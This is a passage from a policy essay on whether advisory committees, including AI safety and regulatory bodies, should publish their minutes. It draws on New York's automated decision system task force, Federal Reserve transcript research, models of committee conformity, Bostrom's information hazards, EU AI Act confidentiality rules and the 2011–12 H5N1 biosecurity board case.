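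Minutes could also have preserved the more specific proposals. Another city setting up a similar group could then have seen which ideas New York rejected and why, which may be more useful than a list of general points that nearly everyone could accept.

Published minutes wouldn't have given the task force any power over the agencies. A department that refuses to describe its software to 20 people in private can also refuse on the record. City staff provided the administrative support, so they would probably have drafted the minutes too, and they could have written something accurate but uninformative, such as "members discussed access to information."

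Richardson's advice to future task forces fits this view. The recommendations include authority to obtain information from agencies, money to pay members and independent experts, and funds for public education, but not minutes. AI Now did want written reasons from the agencies. In its June 2019 comments, included in the AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019), it proposed that agencies release the data needed to check their systems for bias, and that any agency seeking an exemption publicly explain why.

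New York is also a better test for neglect than for capture. The files EPIC obtained from the National Security Commission on AI, which included an outside party's presentation recommending AI tools, are closer to the kind of evidence that would reveal capture.

### Whether detection changes conduct

The task force partly responded to criticism. On 12 February 2019, councillors raised concerns about its lack of public engagement. On 1 March, a coalition of advocates and researchers repeated these concerns in the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Letter to the Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2019). On 26 March, the city's comptroller, its elected auditor, asked the chairs for information about eight types of automated system. The next day, the task force announced the two public forums.

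The timing suggests that pressure led to the forums, though they may already have been in preparation. The task force says its members recognised the need for public input early on. It also modelled the events on those of President Obama's task force on policing, and doing so would have taken some planning.

Criticism had much less effect on the more important matter, the list of systems. In April the chairs had no plan to produce one, and the city still hadn't done so when the final report came out in November. A week later, Peter Koo, who had chaired the technology committee's hearing, introduced a bill to make agencies report every year on the systems they used. Exposure seems to have led the city to make the easier changes, such as those to its events and website, while the harder one needed legislation. Bentham's prediction holds best where the people who find a fault can also punish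 it. A record of an advisory group's meetings doesn't give its readers that power, but a council or a court can use it to decide when to act.

### Who reads the minutes

Bentham's account of the public suggests that minutes can be useful even if hardly anyone reads them. He divided the public into people who pay little attention to politics, people who borrow their opinions from others, and people who examine the evidence for themselves. Publicity directly informs only the last and smallest group, but it improves the opinions that many others borrow from them. Roughly the same thing happened in New York, where a few researchers, lawyers and reporters followed the task force closely, and most people who heard about its problems heard about them from one of these.

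The case for publishing is weaker if the few people who read the minutes carefully are mostly lobbyists. A company with a large policy staff can read every set of minutes, notice which official is wavering and ask for a meeting, while a patients' group with one part-time employee can't. Minutes that attribute remarks to named officials make this kind of lobbying easier, because the company can see whom to approach.

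But well-connected groups often have other ways to find out what is happening. During the autumn and winter of 2018–19, the New York chairs and some of the mayor's staff met a few local advocates and experts without telling the public or, according to Richardson, the rest of the task force. The people with private access there included advocates for openness, but on other bodies they may be suppliers. Publishing the minutes would mainly help people without such access, since those who have it can already get most of the information. The objection is stronger for bodies that limit lobbyists' access, because the minutes might then be a company's best source.

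### Experiments on openness and acceptance

Another reason officials often give for publishing is that people will accept decisions more readily if they can see how those decisions were made. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) describes this as a common motive for choosing open procedures. This claim is easier to test than the one about detection, because researchers can show people different versions of the same decision and ask what they think of it.

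The best-known test is *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011), by four political scientists at the University of Gothenburg. It is an early version of an article published in 2014. Participants read short invented accounts of representatives making a decision in a school. The researchers varied how much the accounts revealed about the decision-making process and measured how willing participants were to accept that process.

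People were more willing to accept the process when they had some insight into the reasoning, but the meeting didn't have to be open. A careful explanation after a closed meeting, called rationale transparency, also improved acceptance significantly. Full openness did better only when the representatives came close to a democratic ideal, arguing rationally and treating one another with respect. The abstract of the 2014 article, quoted in The Living Library's *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, calls the idea of a straightforward positive link between transparency and legitimacy "naïve".

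The record that people accept most readily can be the one that makes faults hardest to detect. In the invented hospital example, a well-written statement of reasons would leave out Professor Tan's remark that nobody had told her about the nine missed cases, and the omission might make people more willing to accept the decision.

Jenny de Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, brings together five scenario experiments, including the one on schools. It sets out four ways openness might increase acceptance: by improving decisions, by seeming fairer than secrecy, by helping people understand the decisions, and by making them feel that officials are accountable. The overall result was mixed, and justifications alone could do as well as or better than more demanding kinds of openness.

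In decisions about life and death, openness could even reduce acceptance. One of the five experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, compared policy areas directly. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) summarises the finding as follows: the type and degree of transparency have different effects in different areas. People may be upset to see officials weigh lives against money, even if they know somebody has to. A board that decides how software should rank emergency patients could therefore lose public support by publishing a full and honest discussion.

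Another experiment is relevant to the worry that a thin record can give a false impression of openness. In *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht used 1,099 participants to separate how open a decision process was from how open people thought it was. Participants who believed the process was transparent judged it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But their belief depended largely on cues, such as statements from outside sources, and less on how open the process actually was. Actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance.

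A body could therefore get much of the credit for openness by publishing a five-paragraph summary and having someone praise it. That is a good reason to set a minimum content for minutes and to make bodies list the kinds of subject they leave out, as the Aluminium Stewardship Initiative does. It does little to justify publishing nothing, since a body that publishes nothing can also call itself transparent.

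These experiments are limited because participants read about a single invented decision, whereas people who deal with a real regulator may see its records for years and learn whether its explanations are reliable. Acceptance also doesn't measure whether a decision is good, and people who accept a bad decision because the explanation was persuasive are worse off than people who object to it.

### Whether reasons alone would be enough

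The experiments seriously weaken the fourth premise if the aim is acceptance. A good statement of reasons is less intrusive than minutes and seems to work about as well. An official who publishes minutes only to build trust may be disappointed.

Publishing reasons alone is less effective at exposing faults, because the body that might be at fault chooses what to include. Jane Mansbridge, the political theorist who distinguished transparency in process from transparency in rationale, counts the facts behind the reasons as part of the rationale. A statement that met this standard would have to mention the nine missed cases. But a reader who hasn't seen the discussion or the papers can't easily tell when such a fact is missing. New York's final report was in effect a long statement of reasons, and the public learned how little information the members had been given only through a Council hearing,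 two forums and several dissatisfied insiders.

A short record would cover most of what New York's critics wanted to know, so the case for publishing doesn't require every body to release a transcript. The record would list the date of each meeting, who attended, what information members requested, which agency refused it and why, and which proposals failed and by how many votes. It would identify agencies but wouldn't need to quote members, so it should discourage frank discussion less than attributed minutes would. Recording names with votes matters more when members have a financial interest in the outcome, as some did on the National Security Commission on AI, because a vote count can't show whether those members voted to benefit their employers.

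## Whether publication makes members less frank

Officials who object to publishing a committee's discussions usually argue that members would stop speaking frankly. The argument is that members care what outsiders think of them, and that a public record changes which remarks make them look good. Members would therefore keep doubts to themselves, follow the majority or speak to impress outsiders, and the committee would make worse decisions.

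In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told Congress that members of the bank's rate-setting committee often tried out new ideas and changed their minds during a debate. He feared that if they had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public, the record would be "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*).

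Evidence that members hold back in public doesn't settle whether to publish. A committee whose members speak less freely may still decide better if they also prepare more, so the claim that publication leads to worse decisions needs its own evidence.

### What copying costs

Three members of an AI safety panel have to judge whether a model is dangerous. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three will be right 34.3% of the time and exactly two 44.1% of the time, so the majority will be right 78.4% of the time. If the second and third members to speak copy the first, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, the same as the first speaker alone. The result is the same if only one of them copies the first, because two matching votes make a majority.

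Copying also makes the verdict look more reliable than it is. When three independent members agree, they are right about 93% of the time. A panel of copiers always agrees but is right only 70% of the time. Someone who reads a unanimous verdict in the minutes can't tell which kind of panel reached it.

Better preparation can make up for some of this. If the prospect of publication led members to study the evidence and raised each one's accuracy to 75%, three independent members would reach the right majority 84.4% of the time. If they prepared just as well but copied the first speaker, the panel would be right 75% of the time, less often than the unprepared panel whose members gave their own views.

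### Why an expert might hide a warning

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguished between letting outsiders see an expert's actions and letting them see the results. When outsiders see the actions, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private information and do what people expect of an able expert.

An invented example shows how this could happen on an AI panel. Half of all experts are able and always judge a model correctly. The other half are right 60% of the time, and nobody knows which kind any expert is. Of the models that come before the panel, 70% are safe. One expert sees signs of danger in a model. Given these figures, there is a 63% chance that the model is dangerous, so the expert ought to warn the panel.

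Suppose outsiders will read the advice but never learn whether it was right. Able experts give warnings for 30% of models, the share that is dangerous. Weaker experts give them for 46%, because they raise many false alarms. If outsiders start with a 50% estimate that an expert is able, a warning lowers it to 39%, while calling the model safe raises it to 56%. An expert who cares only about reputation will therefore call the model safe.

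Now suppose outsiders will learn whether the model was dangerous. A correct judgement raises the expert's reputation with them to 62.5%, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. The expert's expected reputation is 39% after warning the panel and 23% after calling the model safe, so the expert warns the panel.

The example depends on danger being unusual. If half of all models were dangerous, able and weaker experts would give warnings equally often, so a warning would not make an expert look less able. Prat's result likewise holds only for certain kinds of private information. Where it does hold, the public is worse off because decisions are more likely to be wrong and it is harder to tell which experts are good, according to *The wrong kind of transparency*, an earlier version of the article.

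AI bodies often can't remedy a loss of frankness by showing outsiders whether members' advice was right. If a company withdraws a model after a warning, nobody may ever find out whether it would have done harm. The public could then check experts who called a model safe, but not those whose warnings were heeded.

Disclosing the results of decisions can also do harm when an interested party supplies the evidence. *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (2022) models a lobbyist who informs a politician, with a public that knows what the lobbyist wants. If the public can also see how the decision turned out, the lobbyist provides less information and the public ends up worse off. This may matter more to AI bodies than to most others, because they get much of their evidence from the companies whose products they discuss.

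### Admitting weakness in front of others

Prat's expert acts alone, whereas Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modelled a committee of two that can change the status quo only if both members vote to do so. Able members know the right answer, while weaker members have only a signal that is right more often than not. Before voting, members can tell each other which way they lean and how much they know.

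When two members meet in private, the less able one loses nothing by admitting to being less able, since outsiders see only the joint decision and judge both members by it. Nobody admits this in a public meeting. The less able member can't even change sides after hearing the other's opinion, because outsiders would notice, and an able member would never change sides.

If *q* is the share of able members and *σ* is the chance that a weaker member's signal is right, the committee makes the following errors:

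| Type of meeting | Wrongly keeps the status quo | Wrongly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Private | (1 − *q*)²(1 − *σ*) | (1 − *q*)²(1 − *σ*) |
| Public | 1 − (*q* + (1 − *q*)*σ*)² | (1 − *q*)²(1 − *σ*)² |

If half the members are able and a weaker member's signal is right 70% of the time, the private committee is wrong 7.5% of the time. The public committee fails to make 27.8% of needed changes, but makes a change in only 2.3% of cases where none is needed. If change is needed half the time, the public committee's overall error rate is 15%, twice the private committee's.

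Publication therefore suits people who mainly fear a wrong change. An open committee of this kind that had to approve AI models before hospitals could use them would rarely approve a dangerous one, but it would also reject many safe ones.

Fehrler and Hughes then tested the model in a laboratory. Participants told the truth in public more often than the model predicted, but their committees still made more wrong decisions than committees that met in private. The researchers also tried a compromise in which the discussion stayed secret and only each member's vote became public. The model predicted that this would do no harm, but the error rate was close to the rate under full publicity.

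That result is a reason for caution about publishing named votes, which many people regard as a harmless minimum. But the participants' earnings depended only on how able an observer thought they were. Most real committee members also care whether the committee gets the answer right, so the effect should be smaller for them.

When members represent somebody else, publication may lead them to exaggerate their differences instead of hiding them. David Stasavage's *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) considers negotiators whose constituents can't be sure of their loyalty. Such negotiators have a reason to prove their loyalty by taking a hard line in public, even if their constituents would be better off with a compromise. Compromise is easier in private, but the constituents then can't tell a sensible concession from a betrayal.

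### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on real meetings comes from Greenspan's own committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and later extended this to new ones.

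Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they learned that outsiders would read it. The change also came as a surprise and wasn't a response to how the debates were going, which makes it a good natural experiment.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied how often members spoke against Greenspan's proposals in 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, and found that they became less willing to do so. In a 2004 version with the same title, they reported less spoken dissent both on the current interest rate and on the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

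Studying only votes would have missed most of the disagreement among committee members, whether or not anyone published the transcripts. In the dataset that Meade built for *The FOMC* (2005), members disagreed about the short-term rate roughly 30% of the time in discussion but dissented in only 7.5% of formal votes.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examines 5,570 individual recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair in 29% of cases. Afterwards, their rate of disagreement fell by about ten percentage points, and that of the regional presidents by about four.

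### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues used software to analyse the transcripts for four years on either side of the change. They looked at two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented their views of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan said what he wanted to do about interest rates and the others responded.

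In the debate on rates, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited 45% more numbers. They seem to have started reading out prepared remarks instead of having a conversation.

A simple before-and-after comparison has problems because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and because the economy was changing too. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared members who were new to the Fed with those who had about 20 years' more experience. Newcomers should react more strongly to publicity because they still have reputations to make.

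Relative to the veterans, newcomers cut their statements in the debate on rates by 34% of the earlier average and their questions by 52%. They also kept to fewer topics and used language that suggested more agreement with Greenspan. But in the discussion of the economy, they cited many more numbers and raised a wider range of topics than before. Publicity seems to have made newcomers prepare better, then conform when they had to answer the chairman.

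To find out which effect was stronger, the researchers measured influence by whether other members later took up the topics a member had discussed. After the change, newcomers gained influence over other members, including Greenspan, even though they spoke up less often. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

This conclusion is reasonable but less secure than the finding that behaviour changed, because colleagues might take up a topic without learning anything useful from it. The researchers say that their results don't prove that interest-rate decisions improved. The evidence of conformity is weakened because they found no statistically significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent. Their comparison also can't detect a change that affected both groups equally.

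To assess the quality of decisions more directly, Iaryczower and colleagues built a statistical model of whether the economy needed higher or lower interest rates at each meeting, and estimated how often members recommended the right direction. Over the whole period, recommendations were more accurate with publicity than without it, though less accurate during booms.

Their explanation is that members who habitually favoured high or low rates did so less, because they wanted to look like unbiased experts. If so, some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 was bias, and the committee was better off without it. The estimate depends heavily on the model, since nobody can observe what the right interest rate would have been. But it agrees with the influence result, and it leaves out any gain from better preparation.

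Privacy did not free members from pressure to agree. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) studied transcripts from 1966 to 1990, when members thought no outsider would read them. The chair was already good at limiting dissent, because members who dissented lost influence at later meetings. A member who keeps quiet for fear of the chair will do so whether or not the minutes are published.

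### Legislators in Vietnam and governments in the EU Council

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran tested the effects of publicity on people with much less job security and independence than central bankers. They randomly chose 144 delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, and an online newspaper gave each one a page about how they had performed when questioning ministers.

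On average, the pages did not change delegates' behaviour. But in provinces where many people used the internet, delegates with pages took less part in the questioning and were less likely to win re-election. The average result is more reliable, because provinces with high internet use also differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the second result makes sense in a one-party state, where the party has a large say in who may stand for election. A delegate who embarrasses a minister risks losing the party's support, and approval from voters is unlikely to make up for that.

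The EU's Council, where national ministers negotiate laws, is closer to many AI bodies, but studies disagree about the overall effect of publishing its records. James Cross's *Striking a Pose* (2013) found that governments were more likely to take extreme positions when more of the negotiating record was public, which fits Stasavage's account of posturing. Sara Hagemann and Fabio Franchino's *Transparency vs Efficiency?* (2016) found that publishing records raised the stakes of proposing an amendment but lowered the risk that negotiations would fail. Governments might, for example, stop proposing amendments they didn't really care about.

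Neither study was an experiment. Officials may release documents more slowly when a law is controversial, and controversial laws produce extreme positions anyway, so the effect of openness is hard to separate from the effect of the subject.

### Names, live audiences and delay

The 1993 change at the Federal Reserve was much narrower than opening meetings to the public, though people often cite the studies of it as evidence against open meetings in general. The FOMC was already publishing minutes and the votes of individual members, and its meetings were closed to the public before the change and still are. The studies show what happened when members learned that outsiders would eventually read their exact words with their names attached. They provide no evidence that ordinary minutes do any harm.

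The effect of publication depends largely on names, because outsiders can't admire or blame a member they can't identify. Unattributed minutes, like those of the European AI Board, should therefore cause less conformity than a transcript. But they should also do less to encourage preparation, since a member who has studied the evidence gets no public credit for it.

The five-year delay before publication didn't prevent the changes in behaviour. Hansen and colleagues think this is because members were worried about their long-term reputations, which outlast the delay. A delay should work better when a member's fear is temporary, for instance when a government doesn't want to reveal its bargaining position before a vote. It may do little to reassure a young scientist who hopes to work in the field for another 30 years.

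None of these studies isolates the effect of a live audience. The Vietnamese experiment comes closest to showing that it isn't the only thing that matters, because question sessions there were already televised and the pages added an easy way to look up one delegate's performance. A live audience could do more harm than a later record in some cases, since members can't correct a slip before people hear it and may face a hostile reaction in the room. It could do less harm if hardly anyone attends and the meeting leaves no transcript.

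The Bank of England's rate-setting committee separates exploratory talk from finished opinions by having members debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on another. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, after an eight-year delay, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues see little risk in publishing the second day's transcripts, because members have done their thinking before they read out their statements.

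Members can also avoid a public record by talking somewhere else. According to Fehrler and Hughes, Greenspan worried that publication would lead members to have their honest discussions before the meeting. A former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But the regional presidents didn't get these visits, and when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out of their analysis, the results became stronger. A move to private conversations therefore probably doesn't explain most of the change.

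### Company staff, government delegates and scientists

None of this research covers an AI body, and the FOMC is an unusual committee. It meets eight times a year, mostly to set one interest rate, under a chair whose view nearly always prevails. The percentages probably won't apply to other committees. The reasons members hold back are more general, but they depend on whose opinion a member cares about.

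For company staff, the most important reader of the minutes may be their employer. An engineer who privately thinks a rival's safety test is better than her own company's might say so in a closed meeting, but not if her manager could read it the next month. The argument that publication makes members less frank is most convincing in cases like this. It is much weaker when companies send people to speak officially for them, as on the EU's taskforce for signatories of its AI code, because these representatives are unlikely to criticise their employers even in private. Publication might make them more reluctant to ask for weaker rules, but the public may welcome that.

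*Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, by Mattozzi and Nakaguma, models how biased members vote in public and in secret, and tests the model in an experiment. In the model, public votes restrain the biases of competent members, while secret votes restrain those of incompetent ones. Public voting leads to better decisions when the bias is large, and secret voting when it is small. A named vote therefore makes sense for a competent executive whose company would gain a lot from a recommendation.

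Naming members' conflicts of interest, as distinct from their votes, can have a perverse effect. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel whose members file sealed, signed judgements. Each member has a tie that favours one answer. After the judgements are in, an auditor can publish nothing about these ties, identify each member's tie, or publish only how many ties favour each answer.

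The researchers compared how much a member's reputation gains from following evidence that goes against the member's own tie. In a large panel where almost everyone sticks to their ties, the gain is four times as large when the ties are secret, and five times as large when the auditor publishes only the count, as when the auditor names the ties. Naming the ties produces the smallest gain because it gives members an excuse. Outsiders expect a company's consultant to side with the company, so they don't see doing so as a sign of incompetence. Publishing only the count removes the excuse and still gives outsiders as much information about the right answer as the full list would.

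This is a theoretical result, and it holds only if outsiders can't already guess who has which tie. A Microsoft executive's tie to Microsoft, for example, is obvious. The result might be more useful for less visible ties, such as past consulting work or research funding. The panel members in the model also never discuss anything, and their judgements eventually prove right or wrong, whereas advice on AI often doesn't.

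Government delegates have an audience at home. The Federal Reserve's regional presidents are a helpful comparison because each comes from a particular part of the country. Iaryczower and colleagues found that after 1993 these presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own regions. When regional unemployment was three points below the national average, the typical president wanted an interest rate 0.14 points above the committee's choice. When it was more than three points above the average, the typical president wanted a rate 0.14 points below the committee's choice. In the researchers' simulations, larger differences between regions led to more errors when deliberations were public but had no effect when they were secret.

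Delegates to an international AI body might react the same way. If minutes named governments, a delegate from a country with a large AI company could feel obliged to defend it, even while privately agreeing with the others. But voters in that country have a legitimate interest in knowing what their government argued for. Because the delegate represents them, the delegate has a weaker claim to privacy than an independent adviser.

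Independent scientists are the members most like the experts in Prat's model, and the younger ones are most like the newcomers at the Federal Reserve. Many hope to get jobs, research funding or access to models from the companies they assess. A public record could make them reluctant to criticise these companies, or reluctant to be seen treating them leniently. Nobody has measured which is more common.

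Publication may also improve preparation less among AI advisers than among members of the FOMC, who have large staffs and receive detailed briefings before each meeting. Many AI advisers are volunteers with other jobs, so the prospect of publication may make them more nervous without giving them more time to prepare. A body that wants better preparation may have to provide staff support, or at least send out papers early.

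An AI panel can also reduce copying without keeping anything secret, by asking each scientist to write down a judgement before anyone speaks. In the three-member example, this would restore the independent votes that made the majority right 78.4% of the time. Members could still change their minds during the discussion, but they would have to be willing to let others see it, which the weaker members in Fehrler and Hughes's model feared. A chair could help by keeping the first judgements anonymous and publishing only how many members held each view before and after the debate.

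## Safety information that a public record could spread

Frankness creates a separate problem when members are discussing how someone could misuse an AI system. If they explain an attack clearly enough for their colleagues to follow, the minutes may explain it to attackers too. An official who wants to keep such a session secret could argue as follows:

1. Some safety discussions contain information that would help an attacker or a rival.
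2. Minutes of those discussions would pass it on.
3. No edited version of the minutes would be safe.
4. The body should therefore close the session and publish nothing about it.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but whether the second is true depends on the kind of record. A transcript of a security test would probably help an attacker, but the four general sentences in the European AI Board's minutes on its March 2025 safety briefing would not.

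If only the first two premises are true, the body should cut the dangerous passages and publish the rest. The case for publishing nothing therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is the hardest to prove because it covers every possible version of the record, down to a single line giving the date, the subject and the vote. Sometimes even that line would be dangerous. If a regulator called an urgent meeting about a little-known voice assistant, attackers might learn from the agenda alone which product to examine. Most agendas reveal less, because they list only general topics such as AI safety.

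### Bostrom's information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false rumours, even harmful ones.

Three of the information hazards in Bostrom's list matter most for minutes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable person may be able to work those out. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough to create the hazard. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a powerful idea that is already public.

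Attention hazards are a particular problem for safety committees. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find the most promising ones. A committee that spends months ranking the worst weaknesses in AI systems has already done much of this work. Its ranking could help an attacker even if every item on it came from a published paper.

Redaction works well against data hazards, since an official can delete the data. It works less well against the other two kinds. If the minutes have a heading about one company's model followed by a fully redacted page, the reader still knows where to look. The third premise is therefore most plausible when the idea itself is dangerous or when few people have noticed it.

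But publishing nothing is also risky. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the subject is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A secret session that later leaks could likewise attract more interest than a boring notice would have.

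Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is also too broad to justify secrecy by itself. His list of hazards includes an "embarrassment hazard", and he doesn't try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits. An official who has shown that a passage fits the definition still has to show that the harm is serious enough to outweigh the public's interest in reading it.

### Five kinds of sensitive content

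AI bodies mostly withhold five kinds of information, which differ in who would suffer from disclosure and for how long.

| Kind | Who could suffer | For how long | What is sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed vulnerabilities | People who rely on the faulty system | Usually until users have the repair | Mainly the detail; the topic too if it tells attackers where to look |
| Dangerous capabilities | Anyone a user of the model might attack | Until defences exist, which may be never | Mainly the method; sometimes the fact that it works |
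| National security secrets | A country, its staff and its informants | Often decades | Often the detail; sometimes the topic |
| Trade secrets | The company that owns them | As long as rivals don't know them | The detail, and rarely the topic, unless it is an unannounced product |
| Personal data | The person concerned | Up to a lifetime | The link between the person and the facts |

Secrecy about an unfixed vulnerability has the clearest end date, because the details become much less useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. Encryption is an exception, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data they can't yet read, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Upgrading the encryption won't protect a medical record that was already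 copied, so an attack on the old encryption stays dangerous for as long as the record needs to be private.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can help a person do, such as breaking into a power company's network. The developer can add safeguards to its own model, but it can't take back a method that people have already read about. Keeping the capability secret protects less as other developers' models gain it too.

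An AI body often has no choice about withholding national security secrets, because it can't release documents that officials elsewhere in government have classified. Even the topic of a meeting may be sensitive, because a foreign government could learn from an agenda which of its own systems the body had been studying.

Disclosing a trade secret mainly harms one company, and others may benefit. If minutes describe a better way to test whether a model deceives its users, the company that invented the test loses an advantage, but its rivals' products may become safer. Regulators still have good reason to protect such secrets, since companies that fear leaks will tell them less. That concern can justify leaving out how the test works, but it seldom justifies hiding that the body discussed it.

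Deleting a name may not be enough to remove personal data from a public record. If only one engineer was on duty when a system failed, the date and time of the failure would identify that person to colleagues.

A single agenda item can include several kinds of sensitive information. A hospital's report on a faulty AI model might describe the fault, the supplier's design and a patient's treatment. The patient's claim to privacy could last for life, even if the fault is dangerous for only a few weeks.

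### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires people who apply the act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in doing so. The act's introductory text lists the interests they should protect, which, according to DATUREX's *Recital 167* (2024), are intellectual property and trade secrets, the effective implementation of the act, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information.

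The list doesn't mention unfixed vulnerabilities or dangerous capabilities, so officials would probably have to treat them as matters of public security. It also omits personal data, which separate EU laws protect. The vaguest item is the act's effective implementation. It could cover a plan for a surprise inspection, which would fail if the company read about it first. An official could also try to stretch it to any discussion that might make the act look badly run. Embarrassment and the wish for a frank discussion aren't on the list, although the words "in particular" before the list mean that it isn't complete.

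Article 78 limits what people may do with confidential information. It doesn't govern when a body may close a meeting, and it doesn't require anyone to record the reason. The European AI Board's rules of procedure apply it to the Board's meetings and minutes and widen it slightly. The recital protects "information and data obtained", whereas the Board allows officials to redact minutes to protect the confidentiality of "issues discussed". Under the Board's wording, an official might remove a whole subject even if nobody had supplied confidential information about it.

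The same rule also counts against the third premise, because under it the AI Office cuts "certain parts" of the minutes and publishes the rest. Its drafters evidently thought an edited record would normally be safe to publish. Read literally, the rule does not let the AI Office withhold an entire set of minutes.

Critics of Article 78 have mostly worried about regulators' access to information, not the public's. According to an analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the provision appears to balance companies' interests against regulators' needs but is lopsided in practice. The proposed remedy is to give regulators enforceable access on confidential terms. This would help a regulator that needs to examine a model, but the public would still depend on the minutes to learn whether the regulator had asked for access and what it did afterwards.

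### The biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

The fullest precedent for these problems comes from biology. In autumn 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that people could misuse, reviewed two unpublished papers. Both reported experiments on whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. The findings might help countries prepare for a pandemic, but also help someone start one.

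The board's public notice for its meeting on 15 December 2011 revealed almost nothing. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded both studies and organised the board's meetings, announced a 90-minute closed session followed by an open one. NIH's *Notice of Meeting* (2011) described the closed part only as "To review confidential information". NIH cited exemption 9(B), which covers information whose early release could frustrate a proposed government action, but didn't identify the action. The notice appeared three days before the meeting because, NIH explained, the matter was urgent.

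The papers were almost certainly the subject, because on 20 December NIH announced the board's advice on them. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013) includes the announcement among its official statements. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed the advice to the researchers and editors, who were free to ignore it. Any good reason for keeping the topic off the notice had therefore lapsed within eight days.

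On 31 January 2012, 22 members of the board explained their reasons in *Science*. They said they had been unanimous, that the possible harm was "of unusually high magnitude", and that it outweighed the benefits of full publication. They wanted the basic result published so that governments could prepare for the virus to change naturally. They explained this without repeating any of the methods they wanted to keep out of print.

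The World Health Organization then held a meeting of 22 people in Geneva in February. They read the full and redacted versions of the papers under strict security. Some pointed out that the methods weren't new, so a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what was missing. They also saw no quick way to share the missing parts with all the laboratories that needed them while keeping them secret from everyone else. The group concluded that redaction wasn't workable for these two papers. It preferred full publication, once officials had explained the research to the public and reviewed the safety of the laboratories.

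The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes.

At first the public got little explanation for this reversal. According to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, the board's statement on the vote said that new evidence of health benefits had influenced members but didn't elaborate. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gave a fuller account, with the arguments on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable anyone to cause harm in the near future and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding useful information.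 The minority thought Fouchier's paper would make misuse possible immediately, while its benefits would take much longer.

Besides new manuscripts, the board had received new evidence, some of it unpublished and some from a classified security briefing. The public could therefore follow the reasoning but not check all the facts behind it. NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April.

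A week earlier, a letter by Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, had leaked. Osterholm wrote that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) from CIDRAP News, which belongs to the research centre he directs. He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and so had a stake in the decision. He also called the classified briefing one of the most "useless" he had ever heard, though he said he wasn't suggesting a sinister motive.

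Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, rejected the charge point by point in a letter summarised in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said staff had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She wasn't allowed to discuss the details of the briefing, but said many members had found it "thorough and helpful".

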